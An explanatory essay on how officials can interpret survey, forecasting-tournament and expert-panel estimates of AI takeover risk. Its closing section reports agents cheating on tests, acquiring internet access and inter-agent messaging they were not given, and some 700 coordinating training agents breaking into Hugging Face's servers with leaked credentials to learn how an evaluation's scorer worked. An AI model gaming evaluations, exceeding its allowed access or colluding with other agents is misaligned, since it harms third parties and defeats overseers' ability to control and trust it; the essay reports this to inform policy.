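In January 2024, many newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey behind those stories. The title could mean that the survey exaggerated how worried researchers are, which can happen if the worried ones are more likely to respond. It could also mean that researchers themselves exaggerate the risk, which no survey can settle. The news stories certainly simplified the result by presenting one group's median estimate as a joint finding and usually leaving out the word "disempowerment".

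Only 15 per cent of those invited to take the survey responded. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the results, argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risk, so they may not have opened the survey and would probably have given different answers.

Grace defended the survey in Scientific American by saying that people are interested in what AI researchers think. That is a fair reason to run an opinion poll, but it doesn't make the poll a measurement of the risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she wrote that various misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the method was, perhaps partly because her team had described the 2022 survey too briefly. The 2023 team also checked who had taken part and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the characteristics the team could compare, but the team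 could not check whether people who didn't reply held different opinions from those who did.

An official can calculate how much the missing answers could matter. Let r be the share of invited people who answer and s the share of those who give at least 10 per cent. If nobody else would have given such a high answer, the share among all those invited is r × s. If everybody else would have, it is r × s + (1 − r). Suppose that 15 per cent answer and that 40 per cent of them give at least 10 per cent:

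Lowest: 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06, or 6 per cent

Highest: 0.06 + 0.85 = 0.91, or 91 per cent

For the survey of December 2024, 1,489 people answered one of the three versions of the question, out of 19,874 invitations, so r is about 0.075. The published value of s is 0.51:

Lowest: 0.075 × 0.51 ≈ 0.04, or 4 per cent

Highest: 0.04 + 0.925 ≈ 0.96, or 96 per cent

Some invitations went to people who should not have received them. If such people were as common among everyone invited as among those who replied, the range narrows slightly, to between 5 and 95 per cent. With a range this wide, readers can infer almost nothing about the whole group from the survey by arithmetic alone.

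The extremes are not very plausible, however. If non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give an estimate of at least 10 per cent, the share among everyone invited would still be about 27 per cent. That share would fall below 10 per cent only if fewer than 7 in 100 non-respondents held such a view, compared with 51 in 100 respondents. Such a gap is possible, but a critic who relies on it should offer some evidence for it.

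A better survey could be much smaller. An official could pick 200 people at random from the same list and telephone them until most had answered a single question. If 150 replied and 40 per cent of them gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, the share among all 200 would be between 30 and 55 per cent. Sampling only 200 people adds some uncertainty, but the result would still be far more informative than thousands of answers from a tenth of the people invited.

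### Volunteers, wording and averages

Self-selection is easiest to see when people choose to attend an event. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk about the book at Harvard. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered questions before and after it. Kestin and Soares found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was already around 50 per cent before the talk and rose to around 70 per cent afterwards.

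The Harvard questionnaire used nearly the same wording as AI Impacts, so the tenfold difference from the researchers' 2023 median comes largely from who chose to attend, as Kestin and Soares say. They had also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the figures further. The ten self-described experts were the only group in which nobody raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs.

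Interviews with company insiders have the same problem. In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released conversations with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. One put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent and another at at least 10 per cent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admitted the sample was not representative. Palisade had approached people through its own contacts, and most of those who agreed had something to say. An official can learn from their reasons, but the interviews don't show how common their views are in the industry.

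Small changes in wording can also produce large differences in answers. In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment in any way, and the median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others how likely the same outcome was from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10 per cent. These answers are inconsistent, because failure to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all of the ways combined.

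Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. Some of the gap may be chance, and people's preference for round numbers makes it look larger, since the next popular answer after 5 is 10. Another possible explanation is that people often judge a specific story more likely than a general category because it is easier to picture, even though added detail can never make it more likely. "Failure to control AI" suggests a story in a way that "future AI advances" does not. The difference between 5 and 10 per cent is therefore a poor basis for policy.

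Researchers' forecasts of AI progress in AI Impacts' surveys depend even more on wording. In the 2024 survey, the researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. An occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be much closer. Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. If researchers' estimates of when AI will arrive vary this much with the wording, their estimates of whether it will destroy humanity are unlikely to be more stable.

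Finally, a median can hide deep disagreement. If 101 researchers all say 5 per cent, the median is 5 per cent. It is also 5 per cent if 50 say 0.1 per cent, one says 5 per cent and 50 say 50 per cent, but this second group contains two camps that would want very different policies. The mean would reveal the difference, since it is 5 per cent in the first group and about 25 per cent in the second. In the 2024 survey, answers varied widely, with 49 per cent of researchers giving less than 10 per cent, 25 per cent giving between 10 and 25 per cent, and 26 per cent giving 25 per cent or more. An official who reported only the median would conceal that about a quarter of them think the danger is very large.

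Close agreement would not prove much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. Their median estimate was 10.0 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than among human experts. The models have probably learned from much of the same text, including articles about these very surveys. Like the followers of Goldman's guru, they add little to what was already in their sources, so an official who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may not get an independent one.

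### Open letters and expert reports

An open letter, such as the 2023 statement on extinction risk, includes only people who agree with it. Nobody knows how many others read it and refused to sign, or how many never saw it. Its advantage over an anonymous survey is that an official can look up the signatories and check their expertise and interests.

Pollsters have since put the sentence from that statement to other groups. Kestin and Soares report that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, as did about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Among the people who came to hear Soares, 93 per cent agreed before he spoke. These polls do show how many people disagree, but agreeing with the sentence, like signing it, tells us little about how likely someone thinks extinction is.

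The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review of published research, not a survey or a petition. A team of writers under Yoshua Bengio, who has final responsibility for the text, drafts it, and a panel of experts nominated by some 30 governments and international organisations comments on the drafts. The contributors do not vote on each sentence, so an official can't assume that all of them agree with every claim.

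This process is good at catching factual mistakes and unsupported claims. It also favours cautious wording, because a sentence has to withstand criticism from people who disagree. The report states that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control "varies greatly". That would be true if half the experts thought it likely and half thought it implausible, or if 95 per cent thought it implausible and a few thought it almost certain. The phrase does not show how many experts hold each view, which fields they come from or which premise they disagree about.

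The report is also not fully independent of the surveys. Its references include *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, so an official who cites both as evidence of what experts think may be counting some of the same answers twice. The report is more useful as a guide to the evidence on particular claims, such as what current systems can do. To get the detail about expert opinion that the report lacks, an official could ask several panel members privately which of the five premises they accept and how confident they are in each.

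## What forecasting contests and structured debate add

Forecasting contests demand more of people than surveys, where anyone can give a probability without explaining it. Organisers choose participants for their knowledge or their record, reward them for accuracy and have them defend their numbers to people who disagree. If believers and sceptics then agreed on the chance of an AI catastrophe, an official could use the result with some confidence. They haven't so far, but the attempts have shown more precisely than any survey where they disagree.

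Forecasting contests earned their reputation on ordinary political questions, such as whether Russia or Zimbabwe would change leaders. IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a tournament on such questions. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the winning team's best methods for combining forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 86.2 per cent of daily forecasts. Organisers usually score each forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

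According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), superforecasters are the generalists who consistently score best at forecasting, and they made up about 1.5 per cent of a group of volunteers. The paper warns that tournament questions are far tidier than real problems. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) adds that skill in one field does not necessarily carry over to another. Both warnings apply to AI takeover, which is hard to define and unlike anything superforecasters have built their records on.

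### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, as Williams reports in an article written with the institute. The experts' fields included AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and only 32 of them were AI experts. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes four stages:

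1. Participants made their own forecasts.
2. They joined online groups of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and revised again.
4. Participants saw the forecasts and arguments of other groups and made a final revision.

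Participants in the tournament typically spent dozens of hours on it. They could win prizes for accurate forecasts on questions about 2024 and 2030 and for arguments that persuaded others, but a prize can't reward a correct forecast of extinction because no one would be left to receive it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already acknowledged that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such risks because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. For distant dates, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting other participants' forecasts.

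Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think carefully about others' views, but it can't show whether those views are correct. Participants who did well at it tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. But superforecasters outscored experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' estimates, perhaps because they knew one another's habits.

The final median forecasts for 2100 were:

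| Event | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| A natural pathogen kills more than 1% of people within five years | 3.62% | 8.14% |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' figure was a little over twice the superforecasters' for natural pandemics, for which there are centuries of data, and about eight times as high for extinction from AI. The blogger Scott Alexander observed in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that both groups handled questions with clear past data sensibly, but disagreed seriously about events that had never happened.

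"Extinction" here meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. Many participants argued that this was very unlikely because an AI would have little reason to hunt down people on remote islands or in the rainforest. That is a sensible argument about extinction, but it doesn't rule out a loss of control, because a few million people could survive in places an AI didn't care about and have no say over anything else on Earth. An official who quotes 0.38 per cent as the superforecasters' estimate of AI takeover is therefore quoting their estimate of a much narrower outcome.

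### Why nobody moved

After four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future because they could not be embarrassed by being proved wrong. In support, it reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

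This evidence is weaker than it looks. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable should also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The overestimates of other people's worry are harder to explain away, but people commonly overestimate how much others agree with them, whether or not their own views are correct.

The debate may also have been poor. Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. He succeeded mainly with someone who thought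 it was a great mystery how a machine could ever understand causality.

The experts weren't a random sample either. About 42 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. Surveys have the same self-selection problem, and paying people for accuracy doesn't remove it.

### What the first answers revealed

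By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, if each date counts as a separate question. Four of them concerned AI performance. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, which covers many academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth was when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups' probabilities for what happened were:

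| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. That is a good reason to give the experts more weight on how fast AI will improve, which matters for premise 1, that AI will become capable enough. The four outcomes are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be, because anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would probably have done well on all of them.

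Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual participants easily beat educated members of the public but did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. An official who receives an expert's forecast should therefore ask how it compares with one that simply extends the trend.

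The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their long-term forecasts. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried about 2100 than the least accurate quarter. The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts deserved more trust.

One reason is that participants scored so similarly on the short-term questions that there was little difference in skill to compare with their views about 2100. Many questions were also about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, and almost everyone does well on those. A larger set of questions might still reveal a relationship, and another group of answers will be known in 2030.

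The other reason would apply even with thousands of questions. The short-term questions mostly tested knowledge relevant to premise 1, so a good record on them is only weak evidence of good judgment about the other premises, which matter heavily to the disagreement about 2100.

Even the arrival of 2100 would settle little. Suppose that an official is equally unsure whether 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent is the right estimate, and humanity survives. Survival has a probability of 97 per cent on the first estimate and 99.62 per cent on the second, so the official's confidence in the second should rise to

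0.9962 / (0.9962 + 0.97) ≈ 0.507

That is an increase from 50 to 50.7 per cent after more than 70 years. Extinction would be much better evidence, but no one would survive to use it.

### Eleven believers and eleven sceptics

The institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which people who disagree try to work out why, and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and had 11 participants who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned group were all domain experts, referred by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by others in effective altruism. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

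They all estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. It excluded a future in which billions of people lived comfortably under the permanent rule of machines.

The median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent among concerned participants and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among sceptics. Even this small change had little to do with the debate, at least among the concerned participants. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

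Laziness or misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. There is no sign that the groups were about to agree, although a critic could still argue that they needed more time.

Most of their work went into finding cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main question. A person's figures for a crux have to follow a simple rule. The estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is, must average out to their present estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant who starts at 25 per cent. She thinks a certain reassuring event has a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2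 per cent, and otherwise it will rise to 29.7 per cent:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

People break the rule when they say that good news would reassure them but that its absence would not change their view. If they thought there was a real chance of good news, its absence has to make them at least a little more worried.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this a probability of about 1 per cent, but said it would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent, which is still one-twentieth of the concerned group's figure. The researchers expected that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

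This result is less weak than it sounds, because large disagreements rarely have a single decisive crux. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if people expected one question to bring them much closer together, they would probably disagree less already. The groups also differed in the evidence they wanted, with sceptics caring most about lethal technology and real demonstrations of harmful power-seeking, and concerned participants caring most about progress in alignment research. Near-term economic effects mattered little to either group, so an official who waits to see how AI affects growth or jobs is unlikely to learn who is right about catastrophe.

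Another informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Following a trusted colleague can be sensible, because their change of mind may mean that new evidence has appeared. But if everyone waits for someone else to change first, the whole community can get stuck in its current view.

### A disagreement about when

The two groups were much closer on the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. LeCun's doubts about current methods therefore do not explain the disagreement between these 22 people.

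The two groups also gave similar answers when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or a steep fall in well-being. The concerned group's median was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. The sceptics mostly expected any disaster to come later. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

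The last question is probably the most relevant to an official who wants to know about loss of control, because it comes close to the definition of AI takeover, although some participants might welcome such a future. The 405-year gap between the groups' answers matters more for policy than their similar views of the next millennium. If the concerned group is right, a law passed in 2040 may be too late, whereas people will have centuries to learn from mistakes if the sceptics are right.

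The two groups' dates reflected different views of history. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the fact that many other large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. The concerned participants also had more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

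Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about who was right on this last point. One said that believers need long arguments because they are predicting a break with history, whereas sceptics need only point out that nothing like it has happened before. Another replied that this explains why the arguments are long but doesn't make them reliable, and that if an argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, that counts heavily against it. The reply is persuasive as a general warning, but it has less force here because those records come from a world in which things mostly changed slowly, and the habit of expecting slow change led the superforecasters to underestimate AI between 2022 and 2025.

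The sceptics still took the risk seriously. One wrote that governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying as they would to a 25 per cent chance, since both were far too high.

The researchers later published a peer-reviewed article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), in *Risk Analysis*. The original report's stated aim was to explore the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, but the article's subtitle mentions only its "limits". Both the tournament and the collaboration ended long before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so an official could ask former participants, or sceptics in general, whether the attack changed their views and, if not, what would. The institute has announced a panel of experts who will make repeated predictions about AI progress, which should help in judging premise 1 more than the other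 premises.

### How to question a panel

An official who wants estimates from a dozen advisers can use expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability judgements, without running a tournament. Other fields, including volcanology and nuclear engineering, have long used it when data are scarce.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used Delphi, the oldest well-known procedure, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. After each round of questions, a facilitator sends the experts an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to dominate. But experts may still drift towards the middle because they don't want to be outliers, so if they agree after three rounds, they may have learned from one another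 or merely given in.

The IDEA procedure keeps the anonymous estimates but adds a proper discussion. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies within the range.
2. Discuss: the experts see everyone's anonymised answers and talk about the reasons for the differences, with a facilitator who looks for misunderstandings.
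3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. Aggregate: the facilitator combines the answers mathematically, so nobody has to agree.

The second step could be especially useful for AI because people often mean different things by "loss of control". If one expert gives a probability of 30 per cent and another gives 1 per cent, the facilitator can ask each to describe the event they had in mind before anyone debates its probability.

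An official cannot learn from either procedure which expert to trust. Roger Cooke, a Dutch-based mathematician, tackled this problem with what he called the classical model. Experts first answer test questions about quantities that they don't know but the facilitator does, or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which the expert thinks the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers.

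Let p be those expected shares, s the shares that an expert actually achieves, and N the number of test questions. The mismatch between s and p is

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The expert's calibration score, C, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by bad luck. With many questions, it is approximately the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I(s, p). The expert's informativeness, K, measures how much narrower their ranges are than a deliberately vague answer. The weight is then

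w = C × K

or zero if C falls below a chosen minimum. The facilitator divides each weight by the sum of all weights, so that they add up to one.

Suppose that three invented experts answer 20 test questions each:

| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | C | K | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 35% |
| Precise | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 65% |
| Overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 3.0 | Almost none |

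The vague expert is perfectly calibrated, but his answers give little information. The true answers fall outside the precise expert's ranges slightly too often, but he still earns more weight than the vague expert because his answers are more useful. The overconfident expert gives the narrowest ranges, but half of the true answers fall outside them when only a tenth should, and no amount of precision makes up for that error rate.

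The difficulty lies in choosing the test questions. They must require the same kind of judgement as the real question, and no test question can be about a past AI takeover. But an official can test people on parts of the argument:

- For premise 1, what will an unreleased model score on a new set of hacking tasks?
- For premise 2, in how many of 1,000 attempts will an agent tamper with the test that it is supposed to pass?
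- For premise 4, what share of the agents at ten large companies can spend money or delete files without approval?
- For premise 5, how many of 50 acts of sabotage planted by testers will a company's monitoring detect, and how many days did companies take to notice past break-ins?

Premise 3 is mainly conceptual, so it has no obvious test questions of this kind.

An official should use the resulting weights only for the premise that the questions resemble, because in the tournament, accuracy on near-term questions was almost no guide to whose views on 2100 to believe. Giving someone 65 per cent of the weight on human extinction because she was good at guessing how often agents cheat would make the final number seem more reliable than it is.

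### Combining 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent

Suppose the official has two estimates of the same event, 20 per cent from the concerned group and 0.12 per cent from the sceptics, and wants one number. The ordinary average is

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 ≈ 10%

Another rule converts each probability to odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It then takes the geometric mean, the square root of the two odds multiplied together:

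√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, or a probability of about 1.7 per cent

Nothing about the experts has changed, but one answer is about six times the other.

The average makes sense if the official thinks that one group is right and can't tell which. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the true risk is 20 per cent and a 50 per cent chance that it is 0.12 per cent, the overall probability is about 10 per cent. The average also stops a very confident sceptic from cancelling everyone else's concern. If the sceptics had said 0.0012 per cent, the average would still be about 10 per cent.

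That is also its weakness, because the sceptics' exact estimates hardly affect it. One chance in 800 is a hundred times greater than one in 80,000, and people who have thought about the matter for 80 hours may have had reasons for choosing the first. The geometric mean would fall from 1.7 to 0.17 per cent if they chose the second instead. But it gives great weight to very small estimates, and a single estimate of zero would reduce the result to zero whatever everybody else thought.

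The geometric mean has a second advantage: it gives the same result whether the official combines the estimates before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose a discovery is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and both groups accept this and multiply their odds by ten. The geometric mean rises to about 15 per cent in either order. With the ordinary average, the order matters. The groups' new estimates are 71 per cent and 1.2 per cent, which average 36 per cent, but averaging first and then updating gives 53 per cent.

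A defender of averaging can rightly reply that the fault lies in keeping the weights fixed. The discovery was more likely on the concerned group's view, so the official should now raise that group's weight from 50 to about 73 per cent. The average then comes to 53 per cent in either order. Few officials, though, would remember to change the weights.

Both rules give results that depend on who is invited. The collaboration had 11 people on each side because the organisers wanted a balanced debate, so the even split is not evidence of how many informed people hold each view. With three sceptics for every concerned participant, the average would fall to about 5 per cent and the geometric mean to less than 0.5 per cent.

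In the 2025 check, the median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is one argument for combining forecasts. A median helps when some people forecast too high and others too low, so that their errors partly cancel. An official can therefore reasonably take the median within either group. Errors are unlikely to cancel as well across the two groups, because at least one group probably shares a mistaken view of how the world works.

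For that reason, an official should usually report both numbers, "about 20 per cent according to one group and about 0.1 per cent according to another", with the reasons for each, rather than pool them. A pooled figure of 10 per cent would match neither group's median view and would hide the most important finding. If a calculation requires a single figure, the average is the better choice for someone who can't tell which group is right, but the official should also show the result at 1.7 per cent.

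### Whether to use the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures should play no part in policy. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a probability needs some basis. An insurer can use past accidents, and an astronomer can use a well-tested theory to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. For human extinction caused by AI, there are no past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have only their personal judgement. They add that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a better reason than a forecaster's feeling expressed as a number.

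They also deny that a good forecasting record helps, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerating small risks. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.01 per cent and a forecaster says 1 per cent. On average, the mistake adds only about 0.0001 to her Brier score. Saying 60 per cent when the true chance is 70 per cent adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the chance of every rare disaster a hundredfold and still rank among the best.

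A survey of the public, run alongside the tournament, supports this argument. When the organisers asked for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. When they asked for odds of the form "1 in X" and gave different examples, the median was 1 in 15 million. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and would probably be less easily swayed, but the organisers did not run the same test on them, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent reflects real beliefs about AI.

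Defenders of forecasting reply that officials can't avoid probabilities. A minister who does nothing about AI takeover but spends billions on flood defences has made a judgement about how likely each is, and stating a number at least lets others challenge it. Verbal estimates are no safer, because one adviser may call a risk "remote" and mean 5 per cent while another means one in a million. Clancy regards the tournament's forecasts of biological disasters as the best anyone can feasibly produce, and puts the burden of proof on people who would not start from them.

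The first reply is correct, but it doesn't show that any particular estimate is reliable. The best available estimate can still be nearly worthless, and an official who treats it as a measurement is worse off than one who knows that no measurement exists.

Clancy's own work suggests when the forecasts are good enough to rely on. He asked whether faster scientific progress would do more good than harm if it also helped terrorists to engineer viruses. As long as he left out the collapse of civilisation, he could rely on the tournament's forecasts. In his model, the benefits of science outweigh the harms unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15 per cent of people each year, and the forecasts were well below that. Once he included extinction, the answer depended on how much he valued the distant future and on whether he believed the experts or the superforecasters, since he estimated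 that the annual risk implied by the experts' forecasts was 140 times that implied by the superforecasters'. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies fully to this second calculation but only slightly weakens the first.

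## What tests and incidents can show

A test can show that an AI model is able to break into a company's servers without showing that it would do so unprompted, or that anyone would leave it a way in. Loss of control requires capability, propensity and opportunity. An official who reads about an alarming test or an escaped agent should first ask which of the three the evidence concerns.

### Able, inclined and allowed

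Researchers often measure a model's capability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published that month by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, said that agents could complete complex tasks that take people hours, days or even weeks. Both claims can be true, because an agent may occasionally finish a week's work but succeed reliably only on short tasks. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, so it is longer than the tasks the model can complete reliably.

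Some evidence of capability comes from real software. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, reports that new models abruptly raised the number of security flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Attackers could use those flaws to break in, but defenders could also repair them, so the figure is not evidence of a model's propensity to cause harm.

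Headlines about models' tendency to misbehave often leave out how frequently they do it. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating by every advanced model it tested for this behavior. That description would fit both a model that cheats once in a thousand attempts and one that cheats every other time.

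Propensity also depends on the setting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test the company built after the July attack to measure how often a model tries to compromise the computers around it during a hacking exercise. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model was given the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. That is a large effect, but a hundredfold fall could be from 50 to 0.5 per cent or from 1 to 0.01 per cent.

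A company can easily misjudge what opportunities its AI has, because it may know only what it meant to allow. In many of the exercises that OpenAI used to train several research models in May and June 2026, it had not enabled internet access or communication between agents, but the agents obtained both.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published its account of the July attack on 26 August, the same day METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading what the agents wrote to one another and to themselves. These models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, so the investigators could compare the agents' actions with their stated reasons.

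In May, an agent in training left a note on a shared software service asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied, and the service became a message board. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. OpenAI also admits that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation that were using the service this way, and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

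In the evaluation, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a secret code as proof. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task started a new board to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work, and one agent with a large computing budget assigned jobs to hundreds of others.

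On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face that users had exposed on the internet, and the next day the agents got into the company's systems. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. They ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one small process to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

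The first explanations of the motive were partly wrong. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers to the test and might not have considered this cheating. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes. They had read a paper about the evaluation, so they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the codes. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the evaluation made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the codes on the first day and received full marks.

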